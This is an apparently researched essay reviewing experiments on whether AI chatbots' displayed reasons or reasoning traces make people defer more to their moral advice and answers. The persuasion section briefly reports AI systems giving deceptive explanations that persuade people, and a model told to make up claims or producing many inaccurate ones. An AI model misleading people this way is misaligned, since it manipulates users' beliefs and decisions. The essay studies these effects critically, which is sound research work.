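Venerina and colleagues, at the neuroscience laboratory of the Russian bank Sberbank, adapted a classic conformity test in which actors give wrong answers to see whether the real participant goes along. They gave 18 life-and-death dilemmas to 165 people in Moscow, whose average age was 28. In one, a firefighter can save five children only by breaking a window and knocking a man off the sill to his death.

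A control group of 41 answered alone. Another 41 joined a video call with six actors, who all gave the same scripted answers. The remaining participants heard answers from what they believed was an autonomous AI, but a hidden assistant was playing recordings of a synthetic voice. Of these participants, 41 heard only the answers, while for 42 the voice added one or two sentences that appealed to an ethical principle, such as minimising harm. On 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the scripted answer was one that most people would reject, and on the other six it was acceptable. Participants replied aloud and then entered an answer on a private form.

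To score conformity, the researchers averaged the absolute gap between a participant's answer and a "predicted" answer across the dilemmas. If the predicted answer is 5 on a five-point scale and the participant gives 3, the gap is 2. A lower average is supposed to mean more conformity. The group that heard bare answers averaged 1.56 and the group that heard reasons averaged 1.23. Venerina and colleagues report this as an effect of d = 0.80, or four-fifths of a standard deviation, which is large for this kind of research. With about 40 people in each group, though, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.35 to 1.25.

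They also report that an AI with reasons matched the influence of a human majority, which averaged 1.12, but the groups were too small to establish that. The difference between them was 0.11 with a standard error of 0.15, so the human majority could have been slightly less influential than the AI, or more influential by as much as giving reasons increased the AI's influence.

In the group with human actors, 56% of spoken answers differed from what the same person then wrote on the private form. The figure was 2.6% for the AI with reasons and 0.8% for the AI without reasons. Venerina and colleagues infer that people went along with other humans to avoid standing out, whereas the AI's reasons changed their minds. The inference about humans is convincing, but the one about the AI is less so, because people who ignored the AI would also have said and written the same thing, as those who heard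 its answers without reasons nearly always did. People also filled in the form moments after speaking, so we can't tell from it whether any change of mind lasted.

Interviews give the best clue to how the reasons affected people. The researchers interviewed 20 people from each experimental group and lost one recording per group. People who had heard answers without reasons tended to dismiss the AI as unfinished. One was puzzled by an answer opposite to their own, reread the question about a doctor, and decided that they had been right. People who had heard reasons more often credited the AI with knowing ethical norms. One of them had considered an action "categorically wrong" until the AI pointed out that everyone involved was in the same position and that saving five might be right. The researchers present these interviews as illustrations, so they are weaker evidence than a systematic count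 would be.

A more serious problem is that the description of the index supports two readings. Venerina and colleagues derived the predicted answers from the control group, whom nobody had tried to influence. If they used that group's answers unchanged, a low score would mean that someone answered like an uninfluenced person, and the group that heard reasons would have conformed less than the group that didn't. The reported direction makes sense only if the predicted answers were the scripted ones, written to oppose what the control group said. The researchers may well have done this.

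The paper's description of the script doesn't settle this. The methods section calls the scripted answers deontological, meaning based on duties and prohibitions, such as the one against killing. Yet the paper says that Russians already lean towards deontological answers and that the AI's reasons moved them towards utilitarian ones, which aim to save the most lives. One of its two sample justifications is explicitly utilitarian. The paper also describes the choices as binary, but the questionnaire uses a scale from 1 to 5, and an average gap above 1 could not come from yes-or-no answers scored 0 and 1. The interviews suggest that reasons did make the AI more credible, so the reported direction is probably right, but an effect size that depends on this index is a weak basis for a general claim.

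### Thinking shown before the advice

Cox and colleagues asked 234 participants in the United States to each describe a habit they wanted to change and a recent situation that had brought up a difficult feeling, such as an argument with a partner. A chatbot built to resemble ChatGPT replied to each problem with a short suggestion. For two of the three groups, it first displayed a statement of its intentions, which stressed either expertise or emotional support.

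The expertise version raised scores for "understanding and trust" to 71.6 out of 100, from 61.7 without visible thinking. The emotional version scored 65.4, too close to the comparison group to count as a difference. It did better on warmth (4.7 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale) and perceived empathy (55.6 against 45.8 out of 100). Neither version reliably changed how competent the chatbot seemed or whether people wanted to use it again for this kind of problem.

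Three of the four items in the trust score are about whether the chatbot understood the user's goals, needs and intentions, and only one mentions trust. The chatbot's statement of intentions also repeated the user's problem back to them, so readers may have rated it higher for listening rather than because they believed its advice.

The wait is another possible cause. The comparison group got its suggestion without the five-second thinking pause, and several people in the other groups said the pause itself had reassured them. One gained confidence because the chatbot "was really processing before responding". Others found the pause irritating. A wordless animation would have separated the effect of waiting from the effect of the text, as the spinner did in the hiring experiment by Chen and colleagues.

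The only evidence on deference itself comes from an open question in which Cox and colleagues asked how the reply had affected people's willingness to follow the suggestion. Some participants said that the expert tone or the displayed empathy made them more willing. In the group that saw no thinking, one person thought the advice was good but expected to ignore it "mainly out of boredom and carelessness". The displayed thinking could also backfire by leading some people to expect a tailored plan, which made them more disappointed when a single generic sentence followed. That effect might be smaller in a product that gives answers several paragraphs long.

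Such statements may not reflect behaviour, because people judge their own susceptibility badly. In an earlier experiment on ChatGPT's moral advice, 80% of participants said the advice had not influenced them, according to Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?* Yet the answers they believed they would have given without the advice leaned towards what they had read. People can also overestimate how much they were influenced. In the experiment by Landes and colleagues, the laptop sellers' advisers said that relevant reasons had made them rethink, but their answers had not moved detectably further than those of people given no such reasons. A user who reports being more willing to follow a chatbot that shows its thinking might be describing a real change or only a better impression of the chatbot.

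### Liking the reasons

People rate AI-written moral reasons highly. Researchers have tested this with "moral Turing tests", adapted from the Turing test, which judges a machine by whether people can tell its answers from a human's. Participants compare explanations of why an act is right or wrong, some written by people and some by a language model.

PsyPost's *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds* describes one such test, in which 286 American adults compared ten pairs of explanations, one in each pair written by a human and the other by GPT-4. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025) used a more demanding comparison, with advice from The Ethicist, a popular New York Times column. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than the column's.

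These tests show that readers think well of a chatbot's moral reasoning, even compared with a professional's. But people can admire advice without following it, and the tests don't measure whether anyone changed their mind. They also have no condition in which participants see the verdict without the reasoning.

How people rate an adviser also doesn't always match how much it influences them. In four experiments with more than 2,600 people, participants trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones, especially when the AI reasoned in a utilitarian way, according to the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*. Landes and colleagues found the same preference in their first experiment, where participants rated a fictional philosopher with a doctorate as more reliable than ChatGPT. But the same advice, word for word, was no more persuasive when it came from the philosopher.

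In the newest experiment, *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) studied which adviser people would choose. They gave 121 people in the US and UK a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas. In one, the user must choose between a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a work presentation. The researchers used the questionnaire to infer which option each person's values favoured.

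Three chatbots then offered advice side by side. For example, if a participant valued caring for people close to them above achievement, one chatbot told them to go to the party because being there shows care. Another told them to go because it would strengthen their reputation. The third told them to stay at home because caring for a friend over the long run means not overextending oneself. Participants then picked the chatbot they would rather ask about a similar decision.

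People chose the third kind of adviser, which shared their values but recommended the other option, 40% of the time. They chose the adviser that matched them on both values and recommendation 31% of the time, and the one that matched only on the recommendation 29% of the time. Park and colleagues suggest that people may look to advice for an alternative they hadn't considered, argued from values they already hold.

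Participants may also have ignored the reasons and chosen a chatbot for its recommendation alone. The winning chatbot was the only one of the three to recommend its option, while the other two split the votes of everyone who preferred theirs. The questionnaire won't have predicted every preference correctly, and the researchers did not ask people what they would do themselves. The cleanest comparison is between the two chatbots that gave the same recommendation for different reasons. Their vote shares differed by 2 points, which could easily be due to chance.

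Reasons may have mattered more later, when participants chose an adviser for new personal tasks, such as a conflict with someone close. Of those who picked an adviser, 41% chose the chatbot that had matched on both the recommendation and the reasons, and 30% chose the one that had matched only on the recommendation. The difference fell just short of statistical significance. Choosing an adviser also doesn't necessarily show deference, since someone can consult a chatbot because they like its values and then not follow its advice.

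### Why the results differ

The experiments address the same broad question but differ in almost everything else. Cox and colleagues' findings are compatible with the others, since a chatbot can seem more understanding without becoming more influential. But Venerina and colleagues' findings conflict with those of Krügel and colleagues, and Landes and colleagues' findings are closer to Krügel's.

| Experiment | Date | Problem | Reasons | Comparison | Measure | Difference with reasons |
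|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krügel and colleagues | Data from May 2023 | Footbridge dilemma, once | Short written argument | Bare recommendation | Share who approved of the push | 11 points less influence, within chance |
| Landes and colleagues | Published March 2026, with a 2024 model | One everyday dilemma, selfish advice | Four written sentences, including the recommendation | Recommendation padded to the same length | Shift on a 100-point slider | About 3 points more influence, within chance |
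| Venerina and colleagues | Ethics approval in November 2025 | 18 life-and-death dilemmas in a row | One or two spoken sentences | Bare spoken answer | Distance from a predicted answer | 0.31 closer, reported as more conformity |
| Cox and colleagues | Published 2026, with a 2024 model | The user's own habit and feelings | One or two written sentences of intentions, for five seconds | No thinking pane | Ratings of the chatbot | 9.9 points more understanding and trust with the expertise version |

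Length probably doesn't explain the conflicting results, because the shortest reasons apparently had the largest effect. The age of the model doesn't explain them either, since Venerina and colleagues used no model during their sessions, and their scripted sentences were less elaborate than what GPT-4o wrote about the laptop.

Repetition might explain some of it. Someone who hears a voice cite ethical principles 18 times may come to see it as an authority, which is unlikely to happen after reading a single argument. Three good or bad answers from the two versions of AdviceAI changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how far its next piece of advice moved them, which weighs against this explanation. However, three answers may be too few to establish authority, and people read them on a screen. Participants in Moscow answered a voice aloud in a laboratory, where it may be more awkward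 to contradict a statement that comes with reasons than one that doesn't.

The most plausible explanation is that reasons help when the advice would otherwise look like a mistake. The Moscow script deliberately used answers that most people reject. Without reasons, listeners concluded that the machine needed more training; with reasons, they had another way to understand its answers. ChatGPT's advice on the footbridge dilemma didn't look like a malfunction even without reasons, because people can defend either answer. Selling a laptop to the higher bidder is ungenerous to an uncle, but nobody would think the chatbot had broken. On this account, the absurd reasons had the opposite effect because they made a passable recommendation look like a fault.

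No experiment has directly tested whether showing reasons increases deference more for outrageous advice than for ordinary advice. A test would need advice ranging from ordinary to outrageous, with each piece shown both with and without reasons. If the effect is larger for outrageous advice, an average across ordinary advice will understate the risk. For example, people would probably react with disbelief if a chatbot told them to hide their late mother's will from their sister. They might consider the same advice if it came with two paragraphs about sparing a grieving family a fight over money.

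Chance and measurement alone could explain the conflict. The experiment that found an effect had about 40 people in each group and used an ambiguous index, while the two that found none had several hundred people in the relevant comparison. The tentative best guess is that a short justification for ordinary advice has a small effect.

None of these experiments showed participants a modern model's full trace on a moral question. Participants saw either a justification alongside the recommendation or a statement of intentions that had not produced it. Cox and colleagues tried OpenAI's newer GPT-5 but found it too slow for a natural conversation, so even their "thinking" came from a model that does not reason before it answers. A real trace is much longer and usually covers more than one option. On the laptop problem, it would probably discuss the promise to the uncle before reaching the choice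 of the online buyer, so readers would see the best argument against the advice alongside the advice.

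## Experiments with displayed reasoning on questions that have a correct answer

When a question has a correct answer, researchers can measure over-reliance directly by counting how often people follow an AI that is wrong. They did this before chatbots displayed any thinking. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues ran experiments with 1,626 people on book reviews, beer reviews and logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. Explanations, which were highlighted words or short arguments for an answer, made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) extended this work to chatbots and also examined cited sources and inconsistencies. Other researchers have since tested text that looks like the model's own thinking.

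### A fact the AI doesn't have

Chen and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of displayed reasoning. Their 752 participants played hiring managers and earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision. They judged 20 candidates from ratings of education and experience, then another 20 with a rating of personality fit added. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, recommended whether to hire each candidate but was not given the fit rating. One group saw no reasoning, one saw a single paragraph, and one saw three paragraphs.

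The correct decisions came from a formula of this form:

log-odds of a hire = constant + 1.0 × education + 1.2 × experience + 1.5 × personality fit

Each extra point for fit multiplies the odds of a hire by about 4.5, compared with 2.7 for education and 3.3 for experience. Chen and colleagues chose these weights so that the AI would be more accurate than people in the first half of the experiment, when neither had the fit rating, and less accurate in the second half, when people had it. Deferring to the AI was therefore a good policy only in the first half.

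| | No reasoning | One paragraph | Three paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, person also knows the fit rating | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Fall in agreement between the halves (points) | 11.5 | 8.7 | 9.0 |
| Accuracy gained from the fit rating (points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

In the second half, showing its reasoning raised agreement with the AI by about 4 percentage points (p < 0.001), even though participants had already decided for themselves and knew that the AI lacked the fit rating.

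People who saw reasoning gained 2 to 3 points less accuracy from the fit rating, which Chen and colleagues interpret as reasoning crowding out people's own knowledge. But the gain can also be smaller because people started out more accurate. Reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first half, when agreeing with the AI was usually right, so it probably lowered accuracy in the second half by less than 2 to 3 points.

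One of the displayed paragraphs shows how this can happen without an obvious mistake. The candidate has the lowest education rating, 1, and a middling 3 for experience. The AI notes that the company once rejected someone with the same experience and much better education, so it concludes that it should reject this candidate too. But the ten past decisions on which everyone relied also include a candidate with that better education and less experience who got the job, and another with more experience who didn't. Personality fit could explain the odd pattern, and in the second half participants could look up those past candidates' fit ratings, but nothing in the paragraph prompts them to do so.

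The text was also tidier than a real reasoning trace. For the three-paragraph version, Chen and colleagues told a model to read Gemini's raw reasoning and write three reasons "that support the final decision", in the first person, as if it were still working things out. For the short version, they told it to end with a clear decision and avoid anything like "difficult to decide". They wanted to imitate the abbreviated reasoning in commercial products. But these instructions removed doubts that might have made a reader hesitate, so the experiment gives little indication of how a raw trace would affect readers.

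The fit rating resembles what a user knows about a friend or partner, because an AI's argument can be sensible and still leave that information out. For example, a chatbot might lay out a reasonable case for confronting a friend who has cancelled dinner three times, while the user knows that the friend's father is ill. Judging by the hiring task, reading that case would make the user slightly less likely to act on that knowledge.

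The effect could be stronger in ordinary use than in the hiring experiment. Participants received the private fact as a number and knew that the AI lacked it, whereas someone describing a quarrel may not notice what they have left out. But the effect could also be weaker, because a chatbot user can mention the father's illness and ask again, which the participants could not do.

The fit rating was also accurate by design, and a formula fixed how much that private knowledge was worth, so Chen and colleagues could count every loss of it as harmful. In a relationship, much of what people think they know about a partner is interpretation, and some of what displayed reasoning leads them to discount will be a grudge. A user who is sure that their partner forgot the anniversary on purpose, for example, might do well to give that belief less weight.

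### More text, about the same effect

Three paragraphs of reasoning had about the same effect as one. Agreement differed by 0.7 points in the first half of the hiring task and by 0.4 in the second. But the experiment could have missed a small effect of length. The 1.3-point difference between no reasoning and one paragraph had a p-value of 0.053, which implies a standard error of about 0.67 points. If the comparison between one and three paragraphs was equally precise, the 95% interval for the effect of length in the first half runs from about −0.6 to +2.0 points, which includes an effect as large as that 1.3-point difference.

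This counts against the simple form of the idea that people treat length itself as a sign of quality. It fits better with Chaiken and Ledgerwood's account, in which people stop looking for reassurance once they feel confident enough, because a single paragraph might give them that confidence. Waiting time had no noticeable effect either. The group without reasoning saw a spinner for as long as the short text took to appear, so readers of the long text waited longest. They agreed no more often than readers of the short text.

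*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) did find that people were more confident in a language model's answer when its explanation was longer, though they were no better at telling likely correct answers from incorrect ones. This and the earlier result can both be right, because confidence can rise without changing a yes-or-no decision. Someone who goes from 70% to 85% sure that the AI is right about a candidate will follow it in both cases. The extra confidence might still matter for a user deciding whether to end a friendship, for example by making them less willing to listen to the friend afterwards.

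In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) compared a full reasoning trace, much longer than three paragraphs, with a short summary and with the answer alone. Readers rated their trust in the AI at 3.80 out of 5 with the full trace, 3.83 with the summary and 3.61 with the answer alone. Trust, too, depended on whether the AI showed reasoning, not on how much it showed. About a tenth of those who got the full trace described it as a burden, and one asked the chatbot to "dumb it down".

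### Higher trust without better scores

Fernandes and colleagues had 559 people in the United States each answer ten LSAT-style logic questions with a chatbot, which they had to consult at least once per question. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI got exactly half of them right, which meant that anyone who copied all its final answers would score 5 out of 10.

| | Answer only | Summary with the answer | Full trace before the answer |
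|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Score people thought they had achieved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Enjoyment (−3 to 3) | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.32 |

The cleanest comparison is between the answer-only and summary groups, because both used GPT-5. Their scores differed by 0.07 of a question, with a 95% interval from about −0.4 to +0.2. Any benefit from the summary was therefore at most about a quarter of a question out of ten, though the summary did raise trust. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, so scores should have improved if people had learned from the summaries when to doubt it.

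The full-trace group scored worse, but the displayed reasoning may not be the cause. OpenAI doesn't release GPT-5's raw reasoning, so Fernandes and colleagues gave this group a smaller open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b. The two models did equally well on the ten questions, but people could also ask follow-up questions, and the smaller model may have handled those less well. People in this group also had to press a button to see the final answer, and they could choose not to.

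Participants' descriptions of their approach suggest that copying contributed. In the full-trace group, 35.3% described using the chatbot mainly as a source of answers, compared with 27.5% in the summary group. One full-trace participant called it "spot on" and followed its suggestions exactly. Although the button was meant to encourage people to work out an answer before comparing it with the AI's, only about a fifth of the full-trace group said they did so, compared with 28.6% of the summary group. These figures are self-reported, and there are no matching figures for participants who saw no reasoning.

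### Overestimating oneself

On average, people in all three groups overestimated their scores, and the gap was widest in the full-trace group. This was because all three groups guessed that they had got about eight questions right, but the full-trace group scored lower than the others. Reading the full trace doesn't seem to have raised people's opinion of their performance, but they didn't notice that they were doing worse.

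Fernandes and colleagues also looked at why people overestimated themselves, using a mediation analysis. This splits the difference between two groups into a part that runs through some third quantity and a part that doesn't. Here the third quantity was how interesting and exciting people found the chatbot. The part that runs through enjoyment is the product of two estimates, in standard deviations:

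effect through enjoyment = (effect of the trace on enjoyment) × (link between enjoyment and overestimation) = 0.45 × 0.15 ≈ 0.07

A standard deviation of overestimation was about two questions, so enjoyment accounts for roughly 0.14 questions of the 0.70-question difference between the full-trace and answer-only groups. The result for summaries was almost the same. Trust, which also rose when people saw reasoning, no longer predicted overestimation once the analysis included enjoyment. But people who trusted the AI also tended to enjoy it, so the analysis can't separate the two very well.

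The analysis also assumes that enjoyment affected people's guesses about their scores, and not the reverse. Participants guessed their scores before they rated the experience, so those who believed they had done well may have rated the chatbot as more fun for that reason. The randomised comparison does show that displayed reasoning makes using a chatbot more enjoyable, but the idea that this enjoyment then leads people to overestimate their scores is a reasonable guess.

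One participant wrote that the model "guided me step by step" and made them more confident in choosing an answer. Nearly a third of the full-trace group used the trace this way, and they may have mistaken the AI's reasoning for their own. Someone who reads a chatbot's reasoning about a family argument could similarly feel that they had thought it over when they had mostly followed the chatbot.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

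An average score can hide over-reliance, because deferring more to the AI fixes some of people's mistakes and introduces others. Over-reliance is easier to see when studies report separately how often people accept the AI's right answers and how often they accept its wrong ones. The difference between these rates measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. If displayed reasoning only persuades people, without helping them judge the answers, both rates should rise by about the same amount.

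Another experiment from 2026 measured both rates. Participants judged whether an AI's answers were correct on hard problems from JEE-Bench, which draws on an Indian engineering entrance exam. The researchers chose people who lacked the expertise to solve the problems and gave them no other way to check the answers. Some participants saw only the AI's solution, while others also saw its reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a justification written afterwards, or a two-sided explanation with arguments for and against the answer.

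| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Justification written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

The trace raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and didn't change acceptance of wrong answers. The summary and the two-sided explanation both raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. Only the justification raised acceptance of wrong answers, by about 4 points. These figures don't fit well with the researchers' conclusion that traces and justifications persuade people without informing them, and that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

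All of these differences are fairly uncertain. Each percentage appears to be based on about 100 judgements, in which case the trace's apparent advantage over the solution alone (21.0 − 6.2 = 14.8 points) has a standard error of nearly 10 points. The two-sided explanation is the most promising format because it had the lowest acceptance of wrong answers, but the data aren't enough to show that it beats a plain trace, or that a trace does harm. People with no means of checking seem to have accepted about half of the wrong answers whatever they were shown.

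Readers were poor judges of whether the trace had helped them. They called it helpful in 56.5% of cases, and in those cases they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time but judged it correctly only 55.8% of the time. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted the answer much less often and judged it correctly 66.7% of the time. Cause could run either way, since someone who has already decided that an answer is correct will probably rate its reasoning favorably.

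### Where reasoning helped

The strongest result in favour of written reasoning comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave university students LSAT logic questions and visual puzzles that involved finding the missing shape in a grid. In the main comparisons, the AI was right on six of ten items. Students earned 10 shekels for each correct answer, so they had a motive to catch the AI's mistakes.

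Explanations barely affected accuracy on the puzzles. In the first experiment, 27 students gave their own answer, then saw the AI's answer, then saw either a paragraph of explanation from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap of the image. The analysis covered the 206 cases in which the student had first disagreed with the AI. When the AI was wrong, students were right in 33 of 98 cases after seeing its answer and in the same number after seeing the explanation. When the AI was right, students were right in 70 of 108 cases after seeing its answer and 67 after seeing the explanation. Explanations made students more confident. A second experiment with 100 students also found no significant benefit from explanations over the AI's answer alone.

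Among 80 students answering the logic questions, those who read explanations from a language model followed the AI most often when it was right and overrode it most often when it was wrong. They outperformed students who read explanations by human experts and students who saw the probability the model assigned to each option. The probabilities helped little because the model often assigned wrong answers a probability near 100%.

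A written argument about a written passage may be easier to check because the reader can compare each step with the text on the screen, while a sentence about shapes has to be turned back into a picture. Cohen and colleagues consider this a possible reason, but in the August 2026 revision of their paper they claim only that the best kind of support depends on the task setting. The puzzles and the logic questions also differed in the AI model, the explanations and the spread of the probabilities, and the experiments can't show which of these differences mattered.

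In Fernandes's much larger experiment, summaries brought no benefit on very similar questions. However, Fernandes compared the summaries with an answer alone, whereas Cohen and colleagues emphasise that their explanations worked better than other kinds of help. Cohen's students also had science and engineering backgrounds and earned money for correct answers. In Fernandes's experiment, the advertised bonus depended on participants guessing their own scores correctly, which gave them less reason to challenge the chatbot.

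People can be good at finding mistakes in reasoning when asked to look for them. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, asked 125 people to check solutions to school maths problems and point to the faulty step. They succeeded 73.5% of the time with ordinary step-by-step text and between 80.6% and 85.6% of the time with interactive layouts. The study had no group that saw solutions without reasoning, and such a group could not have pointed to a faulty step.

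People may prefer a format that helps them less. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), 50 people looked for planted errors in six kinds of displayed reasoning. They located 95.5% of the errors in plain step-by-step traces and raised false alarms on 7.7% of the correct ones. More people preferred a format that states a plan before carrying it out, but with that format they located only 57.1% of the errors and raised false alarms on 19.2% of correct traces. Each person saw each format only once in this task, so each false-alarm rate probably comes from about 25 traces, which would mean 2 false alarms against 5. That difference is too small to be reliable, but the gap in locating errors is too wide to dismiss for the same reason.

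Readers in both experiments were unusually well placed to catch mistakes. The researchers told them to look for errors, the errors were in the text, and they could check most of them with arithmetic or by rereading the question. In Zhou's experiment, 450 of the 500 solutions in the pool contained an error, so suspicion was usually justified. The hiring participants, by contrast, read an argument that left something out, and nobody had asked them to find fault with it.

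The high error rates in these experiments also make checking seem more worthwhile than it usually is. A user who expects the chatbot to be wrong one time in twenty has much less reason to check each answer than one who expects it to be wrong four times in ten. Models now make fewer mistakes on questions like these than the models tested did, so users have less incentive to practise the scrutiny needed to catch the remaining mistakes.

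### What carries over to moral advice

Some errors in moral reasoning are as easy to check as arithmetic, such as a contradiction in the trace or a statement that the user apologised twice when they wrote that they hadn't apologised at all. But there is no answer key for other errors, such as wrongly giving a broken promise less weight than the user's need for rest.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested how well people notice the first kind of error. They showed 800 people one moral scenario each, with a picture, a chain of AI reasoning and a verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. Some chains were sound, but in others the researchers had added a contradiction, invented a detail or removed an important step. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted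 the system.

| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Step removed | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Readers noticed most of the contradictions and inventions, and agreed less with the verdicts based on them. So people don't simply accept whatever looks like reasoning, even on moral questions. But about 60% missed the removed step, and their agreement barely changed. The question about errors also came first, which must have made people read more critically than they would at home.

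That weakness matters a great deal for advice about other people. A chatbot given one side of a quarrel will nearly always leave out something important, because the user didn't mention it or doesn't know it. The trace can be consistent and accurate about everything the user typed and still have this gap. In the hiring task, people gave slightly too little weight to what was missing even though they knew exactly what it was, so a reader who doesn't know what is missing is even less likely to allow for it.

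Readers who agreed with the verdict also reported fewer errors, though the correlation was modest (−0.29). People may check reasoning less carefully when they like its conclusion, or they may agree with the conclusion because they missed the errors. Only the first explanation would make advice that suits the reader especially hard to resist. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by giving readers the same flawed argument for a conclusion that suits them and for one that doesn't.

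People's initial confidence probably matters too. In the first puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, students who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident in their own, and 35.9% of the time when they were most confident. If moral advice works similarly, a chatbot will more easily persuade someone who can't decide whether they were unfair to their sister than someone who is certain the sister was at fault. In a quarrel, that certainty may come from anger.

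## Persuasion experiments and what they say about the force of reasons

Persuasion researchers have collected far more data than researchers who study moral advice. In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a political statement before and after a chatbot argues for or against it. Their ratings usually change. The chatbot's reasons could cause this, but so could cues such as fluent prose, a confident tone and the belief that a machine has nothing to gain. If reasons cause most of the change, displayed reasoning should matter mainly when readers learn something new from it, whereas if cues cause most of it, almost any text that looks like thinking would have an effect.

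### Facts and evidence

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 UK adults across 707 political issues. They fixed the position each model argued for and randomly varied the instructions on how to argue. Models given the basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points out of 100, while models told to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Telling models to reframe the issue in terms of moral values worked less well than the basic instruction.

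Each extra fact-checkable claim in a conversation went with about 0.3 points more persuasion. That figure is less certain than the sample size suggests, because it comes from comparing only eight sets of instructions, and the 95% interval for the correlation between claims and persuasion runs from 0.05 to 0.99. The instructions will also have changed more than the number of claims. The experiment varied the reasons separately from the conclusion, so it can rank kinds of argument. But no group heard a model state its position without giving reasons, so it can't show how far people would have moved on the chatbot's word alone.

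The extra claims were less reliable, too. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, 62% of them accurate, compared with fewer than 10 claims, 78% of them accurate, under other instructions. Its listeners therefore got roughly twice as many accurate claims and four times as many inaccurate ones. Hackenburg and colleagues also told one model to make things up. This instruction didn't make the model more persuasive, but it raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it was a weak test of whether lying helps.

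### Taking the reasons away

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, came closer to separating reasons from cues. Their participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, rated their confidence in it and then discussed it with a chatbot that argued against it. Earlier experiments had found that such conversations substantially reduce belief. The researchers removed possible causes of this effect one at a time. They warned some people that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange to others as a debate, halved the length of the replies, and replaced the conversation with a single message.

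None of this made much difference. Belief fell substantially less only when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade without evidence or argument. The chatbot still conversed fluently and said that the theory was false, but this was much less persuasive without reasons.

The experiment could easily have missed a smaller role for cues. Costello and colleagues planned for enough participants to detect a halving of the effect, and most of the altered versions had about 130, so a cue responsible for a fifth of the effect might not have shown up. A chatbot that insists a theory is false but won't say why may also seem evasive, which would reduce its influence for a reason other than the missing arguments.

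Other experiments suggest the same. PsyPost reports that in election experiments led by Lin, chatbots lost more than half of their persuasive effect when barred from using facts and evidence. Argyle and colleagues (2025) kept the core arguments much the same and changed the presentation. Neither tailoring the message to the reader nor discussing it interactively worked much better than one generic message. Petrova's *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (2026) reports shifts of about 2.5 to 4 points in each case. Hackenburg's 2025 experiment did find conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, but a conversation also leaves room for more arguments.

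### Bad reasons persuade as well

People can respond to the content of an argument without being good judges of it. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) compared the effects of the same AI verdict with and without reasons. They asked 1,192 Americans to rate 20 headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI then gave its verdict, which was wrong about half the time, and people could revise their ratings. Half the participants saw only the verdict, and the others also saw a short explanation written by GPT-3, an early language model.

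When the AI called a false headline true, the bare verdict raised belief by 0.71 points, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32. When it called a true headline false, the bare verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points, and adding an explanation lowered it by another 0.72. Explanations made wrong verdicts 40% to 45% more influential. The analysis treated all the ratings as independent even though each person gave 20, so the estimates are less certain than they appear from the reported p-values.

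Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This may simply be because people who already believe a true headline can't raise their ratings much when an AI confirms it.

They also compared logically valid and invalid explanations, counting an explanation as invalid if it could be true while the verdict was false. Invalid explanations of why a false headline was true left belief 0.35 points lower than valid ones (p = 0.02), so they apparently persuaded less. For true headlines, where the explanations were meant to lower belief, the difference was −0.31 points. That would mean the invalid ones persuaded slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant.

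The design allows a simpler interpretation. Each of the 28 headlines had only one deceptive explanation, so the valid and invalid explanations came with different headlines. If the headlines with invalid explanations happened to be less believable, ratings would be lower in both cases by a similar amount, as they were. The moral-scenario experiment by Park, Deng and colleagues is still better evidence that readers penalise bad logic, because the researchers planted the errors themselves.

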